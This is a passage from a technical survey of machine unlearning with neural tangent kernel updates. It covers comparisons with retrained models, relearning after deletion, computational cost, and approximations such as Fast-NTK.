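In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-20 as it trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured change as one minus the cosine similarity between the kernels at two moments, which ignores differences in overall scale. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant rate, even in a run whose learning rate never dropped. These measurements are six years old and concern small image classifiers, but they show that a tangent approximation is safest after the first few epochs.

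Fort and colleagues also stopped ordinary training at various points, linearised the network there and trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs, rather than at random initialisation, cut the error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training for all 200. During the first few epochs, ordinary training beat linearised training from the same point even when ordinary training used a very low learning rate, so large training steps do not explain why linearising that early gives worse results.

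In a further experiment on random seeds, the researchers copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies that separated in the first couple of epochs ended in different basins, while those that separated later ended in the same basin, though their predictions still differed somewhat. Basins are different if they are regions of low loss with higher loss on the straight line between them.

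Retraining without the forget set changes the batches from the first step. If training starts from random weights, the retrained weights would probably lie in a different basin from the original ones, and a short step along a tangent could not reach them. At best, the update would produce a model that behaves like a retrained one but stays in the original basin. Starting from pre-trained weights should avoid most of this problem, because the chaotic early phase is over. This is an extrapolation, because the copies continued training on the same data, whereas fine-tuning usually switches to new data.

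The slow drift after the early phase is also a problem for fine-tuned networks, and it may be why Golatkar and colleagues got better results with the Jacobian evaluated at the trained weights.

### A comparison on 1,000 images

Hsu and colleagues compared the update with newer methods, using ResNet-18 and a training set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 200 from each of five classes. They deleted half of one class, so the forget set was 100 images, or 10% of the data, compared with 5% in the original 500-image experiments. They scored each method by its average distance from the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the retain set, error on the forget set, test accuracy, and the share of forgotten images on which a membership attack fails. All figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

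| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget error | Test accuracy | Attack failures | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.96 | 8.33 | 94.80 | 27.00 | 0 |
| Untouched | 99.93 | 0.00 | 95.37 | 4.67 | 7.82 |
| One-step kernel update | 99.93 | 7.00 | 95.37 | 16.00 | 3.23 |
| Fisher noise | 92.67 | 12.67 | 88.80 | 47.33 | 9.49 |
| Newton step on the final layer | 99.56 | 14.00 | 91.80 | 58.17 | 10.06 |
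| Fine-tuning method of Hsu and colleagues | 99.52 | 5.67 | 93.83 | 33.33 | 2.60 |

The kernel update comes second of the twelve methods in the full comparison, far ahead of the two older methods that rely on second derivatives. It trails the top method by 0.63 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The top method's score on the membership attack alone has a standard deviation of 12 points. For six of the methods not shown here, the printed gaps on the membership attack are consistent with a retrained score of about 57%, not the 27% in the table. The kernel update is still second after recalculating those gaps.

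Most of the remaining gap is in the membership attack results. After the update, the attack fails to identify 16% of the 100 forgotten images as training data, compared with 27% for the retrained model and about 5% for the original model. On this measure, the update therefore covers only about half the distance between the original and retrained models.

After the update, the accuracies on the retain and test sets, and their standard deviations, match the untouched model's to the last printed digit. The projection P should roughly achieve this on the retain set. But nothing in the formula protects the test images, and one extra mistake among the 1,000 test images in a single run would have changed the printed average. The simplest explanation is that the update was small and changed the predicted class for seven forgotten images and almost no others. A reporting error could also produce these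 figures. Either way, the identical accuracies are weak evidence that the update matches retraining, because the untouched model scores just as well on both measures.

Comparing individual predictions is more informative. For one set of models, Hsu and colleagues give both the error on the forget set and the share of forgotten images on which each model disagrees with the retrained one. The retrained model misclassified 13 of the 100 images and the updated model 7, and the two disagreed on 9. The untouched model disagreed with the retrained one on 13. These counts are possible only if the retrained model also misclassified at least six of the seven images that the updated model got wrong. Seven images chosen at random would include about one of the retrained model's 13. So the update changed mostly the right images but too few of them, as would happen if its step were in the right direction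 but too short. Golatkar and colleagues added the trapezium rescaling to correct this kind of shortfall. Hsu and colleagues followed their code, so the correction may have been too small here.

Three runs are too few to separate a method's error from the variation between random seeds. If this run was one of the three in the table, the average and standard deviation there imply that the other two retrained models each misclassified six forgotten images. The updated models misclassified seven every time. The retrained models thus differed from one another by more than the update differed from their average.

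The shortfall also appeared when the researchers added faint random noise (standard deviation about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) to the forgotten images. The retrained model then misclassified 31% of them, the updated model 21% and the untouched model 14%. For 48 of the 100 images, the updated model recognised noisy versions more often than the retrained model did, a difference that an audit of only the original images would miss.

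### What the retrained model had already seen

Hsu and colleagues write in their main text that they trained all models from scratch, without pre-trained weights. But according to their appendix, for the 1,000-image test they first trained ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 data set and then fine-tuned it on the small set. "From scratch" seems to mean only that they did not download weights trained on other data.

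The small set is a subset of CIFAR-10, so the pre-training data apparently included the forget set. This breaks the condition that w₀ must not depend on the forget set. The retrained model started from the same weights, so it had also been trained on those images. The comparison still tests whether the update can undo the fine-tuning, but not whether the result resembles a model that was never trained on the images. The overlap may also help explain why the attack identifies 73 of the 100 images as training data even for the retrained model.

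The retrained model was also fine-tuned for longer than the original, 100 epochs compared with 25, so some of the measured gap may come from the extra training rather than the deletion. Pre-training on the same kind of images probably also made the test easier for a tangent method, since fine-tuning needed to change the weights only a little.

The update failed completely when Hsu and colleagues deleted an entire class of 200 images. Accuracy on the four remaining classes fell to 25% on both the retain set and the test set, the same as giving every image one label. The retrained model scored 99.8% and 93.3%. In the linearised network, P would have kept every retained output in place, so either the step went far beyond the region where the tangent approximation holds or the calculation became numerically unstable. A large step is likely because a model that has never seen a class makes large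 errors on all of its images, which makes V large for the whole forget set at once. The average gap understates the failure. It is 35.78 for the ruined model, lower than the 43.89 for the untouched model, because the ruined model makes the required errors on the forgotten class.

Hsu and colleagues did not run the kernel update on full CIFAR-10, citing the amount of computation required. Their comparison therefore does not show how well the update matches retraining on tens of thousands of images.

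### Repeated requests

Developers of deployed models receive deletion requests one after another. In a linearised network, the one-step update can handle them in sequence because the first update gives the same weights as retraining without the first forget set, and the formula for the second request should start from those weights. In a real network, each update leaves some error, and the next one starts from weights that no training run produced. A developer could avoid this build-up by returning to the original model each time and deleting everything requested so far in one step, but the forget set would keep growing, and so would the linearisation error. The developer would also have to keep the original model and the deleted data, which conflicts with the purpose of the deletion requests.

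Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, study repeated requests for methods that work by further training. They report two failures in image classifiers, across several architectures and data sets: later requests forget less thoroughly, and data forgotten earlier becomes recognisable again. Their theory covers a model that is linear in its weights and has a squared loss, so it also applies to a linearised network if the rows of the Jacobian serve as the input features. Each request takes one gradient step that raises the loss on the forget set and, optionally, lowers it on the retain set. The new weights are

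w_t = (I + F_t − λR_t) w_(t−1) − c_t,

where F_t and R_t measure how strongly the forgotten and retained examples respond to each direction in weight space, λ sets the importance of the retain set, and c_t depends on the labels.

Suppose that successive forget sets share some directions, and that in those directions F_t exceeds λR_t by at least ρ. The matrix in front of the old weights then multiplies their components in those directions by at least 1 + ρ at every request. With ρ = 0.1, twenty requests give a factor of at least 6.7. The weights can stay bounded only if later updates either become weaker in the shared directions, which leaves new data poorly forgotten, or cancel earlier updates, which restores previously forgotten data.

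The argument depends on the forget term outweighing the retain term in the shared directions, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough retain term prevents the growth. The argument also concerns methods that keep increasing the loss on the forget set. The one-step update doesn't do this, because it moves the outputs for the forgotten data to a specific target, the retrained network's prediction. Its weakness under repeated requests is the error that each approximation leaves.

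### Relearning after deletion

A model can match a retrained one right after deletion and then drift away from it as training continues. Fazel and colleagues show this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each entity and relation and use them to score possible facts. At first, an earlier method called GraphDPO ranked the forgotten facts in the FB15k-237 benchmark graph nearly as low as the retrained model did. Ordinary training on other facts then restored about as much as GraphDPO had removed, even after subtracting the retrained model's own recovery.

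They predict this recovery with the same least-squares formula that underlies the one-step update, but apply it to the training that follows the deletion. Let δ be the weight change that removed the facts. In the linearised model, later training pulls the weights back wherever δ disturbed the scores of the facts in that training. If the tangent kernel of those facts has eigenvalue μ in some direction, the share of δ that survives there is

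σ/(μ + σ),

where σ becomes smaller the longer the later training lasts. With σ = 0.1, 9% of the change survives in a direction with μ = 1, and 91% survives where μ = 0.01. In a direction that does not affect the later facts at all, the whole change survives.

Without weight decay, P confines the one-step update to directions that do not affect the retained outputs, so in a linearised network further training on the retain set would not reverse any of the update. The update can still change the outputs on new examples, because their rows were not part of P.

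Fazel and colleagues build the prediction into the forgetting loss so that it favours changes that later training will not undo. In tests with three types of embedding, their method cut the excess recovery by 46–63% on FB15k-237 and by 50–82% on a second graph, CoDEx-L, compared with the strongest earlier method for such graphs. The prediction assumes that the gradients stay fixed during the later training, and it replaces the real ranking loss with a squared loss and the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent. It is also much easier to compute here than in a deep network. A fact's score depends on only three rows of numbers, so most pairs of facts share no rows and most kernel entries are zero, whereas in an image classifier nearly every example affects nearly every weight.

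The only one of these analyses with tests on a large language model is by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, into components ordered by how much they vary across the forget set. Existing unlearning methods mostly changed the few components with the highest variance, and fine-tuning on part of the forgotten data often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components. The linearised theory gives the recovered share of a component with variance s as about

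1 − e^(−csT)

after T steps of relearning, for some constant c. This is the same exponential as in early stopping, so low-variance components recover far more slowly.

Xiao and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the tangent kernel between any two inputs is close to the same constant times the identity matrix. If this held exactly, training on one input would change the activations on every other input in the same way, so it would be impossible to forget some data and keep the rest. They use the assumption only to find how recovery depends on variance, and they list the linearisation among their limitations.

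The method they derive from it directs forgetting into low-variance components, and its benefit depends heavily on what it is combined with. On questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, a standard method called RMU cut accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but relearning brought it back to 54.6%. When the new technique was added to RMU alone, accuracy after relearning was still 53.9%. The best combination paired the new technique with a different base method and an existing technique that filters gradients. Its accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% without the new technique. These experiments compare unlearned models with one another and with the original Llama model, but not with a model retrained without the data, so they measure how well forgetting withstands relearning, not how closely it matches retraining.

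## Why the cost grows with samples, classes and weights

Hsu and colleagues could not run the one-step update on full CIFAR-10 because it required too much computation. Most of that computation comes from the tangent kernel, whose size grows with the square of the number of training examples. The computation for retraining grows only in proportion to that number, so beyond a certain training set size, the update requires more computation than the retraining it is meant to replace.

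### Counting entries and operations

With n training examples, c outputs and p weights, the Jacobian is a cn-by-p matrix and the kernel is cn by cn. Computing one kernel entry takes about 2p operations. The kernel is symmetric, so only about half of its entries need computing, which takes about p(cn)² operations in total. Solving equations exactly with the kernel usually means factorising it into triangular matrices, which takes another (cn)³/3 operations.

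With ten times as many examples, the Jacobian is ten times as large, the kernel takes a hundred times as much space and work, and the factorisation takes a thousand times as much. Extra classes have the same effect, because only the product cn matters. Extra weights do less harm. The Jacobian and the work of forming the kernel grow in proportion to p, and the kernel's size does not depend on p at all. (The next section covers methods that reduce p.)

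The table's figures are based on 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, and a network with 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18. ImageNet-1k contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| | 500 images, 5 classes | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images, 10 classes) | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (cn) | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.28 billion |
| Jacobian | 110 GB | 22 TB | 56,000 TB |
| Kernel | 25 MB | 1 TB | 6.6 million TB |
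| Operations to form the kernel | 7 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations to factorise it | 5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

With 500 images, the Jacobian is 4,400 times as large as the kernel and does not fit in the memory of many GPUs. A program can avoid storing it by computing the kernel one layer or one block of rows at a time and discarding each piece after use. The final weight change does not require a stored Jacobian either, because multiplying Jᵀ by a single vector takes one ordinary backward pass through the data.

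For CIFAR-10, the kernel fits on a disk but not in the memory of a typical machine, and the main problem is the time needed to form it. In *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes 63 hours for ResNet-18 in 32-bit precision on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and 177 hours for the larger ResNet-50. They computed the exact determinant of the ResNet-50 kernel, which requires a full factorisation, in 8.8 days. Most of that time probably went into forming the kernel.

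For ImageNet-1k, the obstacle is the size of the kernel itself, which would take 6.6 exabytes, or 13.1 exabytes in 64-bit precision. Ameli and colleagues describe the 64-bit figure as ten times CERN's storage capacity. The kernel would also have more than a hundred times as many rows as the network has weights, so the solution would need the p-by-p matrix JᵀJ instead. That matrix does not grow with n, but with 11 million weights it still takes about 480 TB.

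Golatkar and colleagues estimate that computing and storing the projection P naively takes memory proportional to c²n² and time proportional to pc²n², where n counts only the retained examples. These are the size of the kernel and the time needed to form it. The estimate leaves out the Jacobian, which takes far more memory at their scale, and the cubic time needed for solving, which is negligible there but not on larger data sets. They point to older numerical methods that build such a projection one row at a time without holding all of it in memory. These methods would save memory, but the time would still be quadratic because each new row has to be compared with all the earlier ones.

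### When retraining becomes cheaper

A rough calculation, not taken from any paper, shows when the two computations take the same number of operations. The usual ResNet-18 for 32-pixel images needs about 0.56 billion multiplications per forward pass, summed over its layers, or 1.1 billion operations counting additions. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so one epoch takes 3.3 billion operations per image. Several of the CIFAR-10 experiments train for 200 epochs, so retraining takes 660 billion operations per image.

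With 10 classes, forming the kernel takes 11 million × 100 × n², or 1.1 billion × n², operations. The two costs are equal when

1.1 billion × n² = 660 billion × n,

which gives n = 600. Computing the Jacobian rows in the first place adds the equivalent of about seven epochs, which barely changes the result.

For this network, forming the kernel costs as much as nc²/300 epochs of training. The crossover therefore moves in proportion to the number of epochs and falls with the square of the number of classes:

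| Epochs of retraining | 1 output | 5 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7,500 images | 300 | 75 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 3 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 6 |

The published tests of the full update were close to these limits. Computing the kernel for 500 images in five classes takes as much computation as 42 epochs of training, and the one for Hsu and colleagues' 1,000 images takes as much as 83. They retrained for 100 epochs, so the update saved little computation even there. Starting from a pre-trained network improves the tangent approximation, but it also shortens retraining, which leaves less computation for the update to save.

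On full CIFAR-10, computing the kernel takes about as many operations as 83 retrainings of 200 epochs each. If the H100 ran at the speed implied by the 63-hour estimate, each retraining would take about 45 minutes. The ratio of actual running times could be several times higher or lower, because running time doesn't depend only on the number of operations. For example, GPUs often multiply large matrices more efficiently than they train convolutional networks, which would make the kernel relatively faster. But the two running times would still grow at different rates.

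The comparison changes if one kernel serves many deletion requests. Suppose a developer has stored the inverse K⁻¹ and the coefficients a = K⁻¹(Y − f₀) for all the data. Let B be the block of K⁻¹ with retained examples in its rows and forgotten ones in its columns. The block for the forgotten examples alone is the matrix M from the update formula. The coefficients after deletion are then

aᵣ − B M⁻¹ a_f.

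In the two-weight example from the derivation, K⁻¹ is [2 −1; −1 1] and the coefficients are −1 and 2. The formula gives −1 − (−1) × 1 × 2 = 1, which is the coefficient from training on the retained example alone. For one deleted CIFAR-10 image, B has ten columns, so the calculation is quick. Turning the new coefficients into weights takes about as much computation as one epoch of training.

Forming and inverting the CIFAR-10 kernel could therefore save as much compute as it uses after roughly 90 separate requests. Saving compute is much harder if the developer would otherwise collect requests and retrain once for all of them. The calculation also assumes that the linear approximation still holds at this size.

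### Faster ways to compute the exact kernel

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) reduces the work per pair of images without changing the result. The standard method computes both Jacobians and multiplies them, which takes about c²p operations per pair.

One of the two alternatives avoids multiplying whole Jacobians. For each class, it runs a backward pass on one image to get a direction in weight space, then uses a Jacobian-vector product to compute how a small step in that direction would change the outputs on the other image. This product takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so each pair of images needs about c forward passes instead of c²p operations.

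This method helps when a forward pass takes fewer than cp operations. In a fully connected network, each weight is used in one multiplication per forward pass, so the method reduces the number of operations roughly c-fold. A convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes many more operations than there are weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a forward pass takes 1.1 billion operations and cp is 110 million, so this method would be about ten times slower than the standard one.

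The other method, which they call structured derivatives, exploits repetition inside the Jacobian. Consider a fully connected layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of W × W weights. The derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to those weights consist of zeros and copies of x. For two images with layer inputs x₁ and x₂, the layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore

(x₁ · x₂) × B₁B₂ᵀ,

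where B₁ and B₂ hold the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's outputs. The work per pair falls from about c²W² to c²W. In a layer 1,000 units wide, that is a thousandfold saving.

Using the same type of GPU as earlier studies, Novak and colleagues computed the kernel of a convolutional network with 2,048 channels per layer. The earlier studies had stopped at 128 channels, so this network had at least 256 times as many weights. For ImageNet classifiers, they computed the full 1,000-by-1,000 block for a pair of images, which was often possible only with structured derivatives. Earlier studies of the same kinds of network had used only a single output.

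Li and colleagues object that fast kernel methods are often tailored to particular kinds of network and may still be too slow for large ones. The first objection doesn't really apply here, since the code accepts any differentiable function, although the speedup depends on the architecture. The second is fair. Applying the published formula for computation to ResNet-18's layers, and ignoring constant factors, suggests a speedup of about seven times with ten classes, which would move the crossover from 600 images to about 4,000. But the number of pairs still grows as n², and the finished kernel still takes (cn)² entries of memory.

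### Dropping the output dimension

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, remove the class dimension from the kernel. They add up the network's c outputs, divide the sum by √c and compute the gradient of the result for each example. The resulting kernel has one row per example, and all classes share it. In effect, this replaces a c-way classifier with c separate classifiers that each distinguish one class from the rest.

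Memory falls by a factor of c², and the computation for an exact solution falls by a factor of up to c³. For CIFAR-10 in 64-bit precision, the kernel shrinks from about 1.8 TB to 18 GB, and computing it takes 2.5 billion Jacobian-vector products instead of 250 billion. The ImageNet-1k kernel shrinks from 6.6 exabytes to 6.6 TB in 32-bit precision. By the estimate above, the crossover for a 200-epoch retraining rises to 60,000 images, just above the size of CIFAR-10. Mohamadi and colleagues still call their kernel "rather expensive" compared with ordinary training, and its size still grows with n².

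The approximation assumes that the kernel entries linking different classes are small and that the similarities between examples are much the same for every class. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this becomes true in wide networks at random initialisation. With high probability, the relative error in the kernel shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The proof does not cover trained networks, and in their experiments on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the difference between the approximate and exact kernels often grew during training.

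Mohamadi and colleagues used each kernel to fit 1,000 images and predict the labels of 500 others. The difference between the predictions almost vanished after 50 epochs of training the network, even though the kernels diverged, and the researchers could not explain why. The approximate kernel was usually slightly more accurate, possibly because its simpler form acts as a regulariser.

Predictions similar to the exact kernel's are encouraging for classification but weaker evidence that an approximation will work for unlearning. The one-step update depends on the difference between two solutions, and in Hsu and colleagues' comparison that difference changed only about seven predictions. An approximation that agreed with the exact kernel on 99% of 1,000 images could still get all of them wrong.

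Inverting the kernel also magnifies the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, where the approximation can be poor. Ameli and colleagues compared the log-determinants of the exact and single-output kernels. A log-determinant is sensitive to small eigenvalues because it sums the logarithms of all the eigenvalues. For ResNet-9 on 1,000 images, the exact value per image was −0.5 and the single-output kernel gave −13.9. For MobileNet on handwritten digits, the exact value was −81.0 and the single-output kernel gave −19.9. The two values were close only for ResNet-18, at −15.5 and −14.9.

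### Rounding errors in a nearly singular kernel

Those small eigenvalues also limit exact calculations. The condition number of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it bounds how much solving equations with that matrix can magnify a relative error. Ameli and colleagues found condition numbers above 10¹² for their kernels. Their rule of thumb is that 32-bit arithmetic loses significant precision when the condition number exceeds about 10⁶.

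Part of the problem comes from multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose, which squares the condition number. Suppose two examples have Jacobian rows (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0). The exact kernel has one entry of 1.00000001 and three entries of 1. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the computer stores all four entries as 1. The Jacobian's rows still differ, but the stored kernel's rows are identical, so it has no inverse. In real kernels, rounding can also turn small eigenvalues negative, which makes the usual factorisation fail.

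Switching to 64-bit numbers helps but doubles the memory. The problem is smaller if training used the penalty λ, because then no eigenvalue can fall below λ. With λ = 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 10,000, the condition number is about 100,000, which 32-bit arithmetic can handle.

### Iterative and low-rank solvers

Conjugate gradient is a standard way to avoid the cubic factorisation. It refines an approximate solution in steps, each of which multiplies the kernel matrix by one vector, and it needs more steps when the condition number is high. A preconditioner, an easily inverted approximation of the matrix, reduces the number of steps. *Robust, randomized preconditioning* (2023) proves that a preconditioned version can solve a kernel regression on n examples in about n² operations, provided the eigenvalues shrink fast enough. *Preconditioning without a preconditioner* (2025) describes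 a randomised variant that works on several vectors at once and provably outperforms a broad class of preconditioned methods.

These advances help with kernels whose entries take little computation. They help much less with a tangent kernel, because most of the computation goes into forming the matrix. On CIFAR-10, forming the matrix takes about 66 times as many operations as factorising it, so even a solver that took no operations would save less than 2% of the total. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) considers recomputing kernel entries when they are needed instead of storing them, but with a tangent kernel that would repeat the largest computation at every step. According to *Have ASkotch* (2024), preconditioned conjugate gradient is difficult to scale beyond about 100,000 examples even for ordinary kernels, because each step still takes n² operations.

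The Nyström approximation computes only m of the kernel's rows, called landmarks, and estimates the remaining entries from them. For CIFAR-10 with 5,000 landmarks, the stored part takes up 10 GB instead of 1 TB, and forming it takes about as much compute as 1.7 retrainings instead of 83. If m stays fixed, memory and compute grow only in proportion to n. *BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti et al., 2026) combines this approximation with conjugate gradient and a preconditioner whose memory use does not depend on the size of the data set. It matches or beats the best existing solvers on standard large benchmarks.

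Li and colleagues leave low-rank approximation of the tangent kernel to future work. It needs care because it can discard what distinguishes a forgotten example from the retained ones, and the update depends on that difference. In the earlier example of two photographs with similarity 0.99 and conflicting labels, deleting the second photograph should raise its output by 1.99. With the retained photograph as the only landmark, the approximation represents the forgotten one as a slightly weaker copy of it. The approximate model therefore cannot fit both labels before the deletion, and its output on the forgotten photograph rises by only about 0.99.

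Including the forgotten examples among the landmarks would keep their similarities exact, with a little extra computation per request. A strong penalty λ would also make the discarded directions matter less, because training would have used them less.

A solver can also apply the kernel without forming it. Multiplying the kernel by a vector takes one backward pass and one Jacobian-vector product over the data, which is about two epochs' work. A hundred solver steps would take about as much computation as retraining for 200 epochs. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) provides software for these multiplications. A later section explains how to train a linearised network with the same operations.

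| Approach | Work to form the kernel | Memory for the kernel | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full kernel, factorised | p(cn)² | (cn)² | Quadratic to form, cubic to solve |
| Structured derivatives | A fraction of p(cn)² | (cn)² | Unchanged |
| Single-output kernel | pn² | n² | Unchanged, but much smaller constants |
| Preconditioned conjugate gradient | p(cn)² | (cn)² | Quadratic throughout, if few steps suffice |
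| Nyström with m landmark rows | About 2pcnm | cnm | Linear while m stays fixed |
| Kernel applied through the network | None | None | Linear per step |

The compute time of the two linear methods can still grow faster than n in practice. A more varied data set may need more landmarks. The largest eigenvalue also tends to grow with the number of overlapping examples, which increases the condition number and the number of solver steps.

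### Estimating or compressing the kernel

Several recent methods estimate properties of the kernel from samples. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025) estimates its trace and overall size from random pairs of examples, random combinations of outputs and compressed gradients. Dividing the square of the trace by the sum of the squared entries gives a rough count of the directions that account for most of the kernel. A developer could use this count to judge whether a low-rank approximation is worth trying. Ameli and colleagues extrapolated the log-determinant for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 of them, with an error of 0.02%, in an hour and a half. Deletion requires solving a system of equations, which neither calculation does.

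*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates the kernel by averaging over random vectors. As with other averages of this kind, each additional correct decimal place takes about a hundred times as many vectors, so the method is poorly suited to a matrix whose smallest eigenvalues matter.

Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead reduce the number of examples by replacing the training set with a much smaller set of synthetic images. This cuts the number of Jacobian calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. They then shorten the gradients by random projection (covered later) and merge them into a few synthetic gradients. Together, these steps reduce computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000. They tested the method with ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a small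 ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The savings are possible because much of the information in the kernels is redundant. With 500 synthetic images, between 31 and 41 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in each class's kernel. Five synthetic gradients were enough to classify 76% of test images correctly and to match the original network's predictions on 78%.

That level of agreement is too low for a deletion that should change only a handful of predictions. More fundamentally, each synthetic image blends information from many training images, so no row of the compressed kernel corresponds to the photograph that someone wants removed. To delete it, Mahowald and colleagues' method would have to rebuild the synthetic set from the retained images.

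## Linearising only a small part of the network

The computing resources needed for the tangent kernel also depend on the number of weights, which a developer can reduce without replacing any training images. In their Fast-NTK method, Li and colleagues fine-tune between 0.05% and 4.88% of a pre-trained network's weights, freeze the rest, and apply the one-step update only to the fine-tuned weights. The frozen weights need no update because fine-tuning never changed them. Fine-tuning fewer weights shrinks the Jacobian but not the kernel, whose size depends only on the number of examples and outputs.

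In convolutional networks, Fast-NTK trains the batch-normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by one number and add another. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters and 64 input channels has 576 weights per output channel, while the normalisation layer after it has two. The trainable share is 0.51% in ResNet-110 and 4.88% in MobileNetV2. It is higher in MobileNetV2 partly because many of the filters take a single input channel and so have only nine weights each.

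In vision transformers, the attention blocks compare patches of the image using vectors called keys and then mix other vectors called values. Fast-NTK appends ten trainable vectors, called prompts, to the keys and values. In ViT-Base, the largest network tested, 0.05% of the parameters are trainable with ten classes and 0.09% with fifty. This increase suggests the count includes the final layer, which has separate weights for each class.

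### A smaller Jacobian and the same kernel

The largest test used ViT-Base, which has 88 million weights, and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes. The Jacobian has one row for each image and class, or 50,000 rows in total. The table compares the resources needed to linearise all the weights with those needed to linearise only the roughly 44,000 that Fast-NTK trains, using 32-bit numbers.

| | All 88 million weights | 44,000 weights |
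|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 17.6 TB | 8.8 GB |
| Kernel | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| Operations to form the kernel | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations to factorise it | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| The p-by-p matrix JᵀJ | 31,000 TB | 7.7 GB |

The Jacobian now fits on a single GPU, and forming the kernel takes a two-thousandth of the work. But with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the kernel would still take up 1 TB, and factorising it would require about four times as many operations as forming it. Computing the Jacobian rows also takes ten backward passes per image, mostly through frozen layers, which is roughly the work of five or six epochs of prompt tuning. Retraining takes less compute too, because it only has to fit the same small set of weights. Li and colleagues report the share of trainable weights but no running times, so their results don't show how much time the update saves.

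Having few trainable weights also creates a problem for the formula. ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million weights, so 0.51% is fewer than 9,000. With 100 images in each of ten classes, and one class forgotten, the retain set has 900 images with ten outputs each, which gives 9,000 rows. Because there are more rows than weights, the retain kernel has no inverse. The rows can also span the whole weight space, leaving no direction for a step that preserves all the retained outputs. The printed formula has no penalty λ to fix this, so the code probably does something more, such as adding a penalty or using fewer outputs per image.

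When rows outnumber weights, solving the equations with JᵀJ + λI is better and gives the same answer as the penalised kernel. For the ViT-Base example, this matrix takes 7.7 GB regardless of the number of images, so memory no longer grows with the square of that number. Li and colleagues don't use this form, although it benefits most from a small trainable part.

The penalty must be chosen carefully, as Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*. They applied a Newton step to all 20,728 weights of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. With a penalty of 0.001, the step had a length of about 839 and cut accuracy on the retained images to 9%, about the same as guessing. Their alternative, in which the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the step, produced a step of length 0.36 and a retain accuracy of 86%, close to the retrained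 model's 87%, but it took 6,355 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining. They used the full matrix of second derivatives, which is much slower to compute than JᵀJ.

Training fewer weights may also make the tangent approximation less accurate. The full kernel is the sum of the contributions from the trainable and frozen weights, so freezing some weights can increase the smallest weight change that fits the data, but never reduce it. If the trainable weights contribute a hundredth of every kernel entry, they have to move ten times as far as the full set would. The effect on accuracy depends on how sharply the outputs curve as the weights move. Li and colleagues did not measure the linearisation error.

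### Forgetting whole classes

Li and colleagues used convolutional networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. They fine-tuned these on small parts of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and then deleted one entire class. The table gives accuracies in percent for 500 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images in total on ImageNet-R. "Random" is the baseline that trains on the forgotten images with random labels.

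| Network and data | Retain: Fast-NTK | Retain: random | Retain: retrained | Held-out: Fast-NTK | Held-out: random | Held-out: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 79.0 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
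| ViT-Tiny, 20 classes of ImageNet-R | 66.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 45.4 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| ViT-Small, 20 classes of ImageNet-R | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| ViT-Base, 20 classes of ImageNet-R | 40.8 | 23.6 | 37.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 30.3 |
| ViT-Base, 50 classes of ImageNet-R | 17.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |

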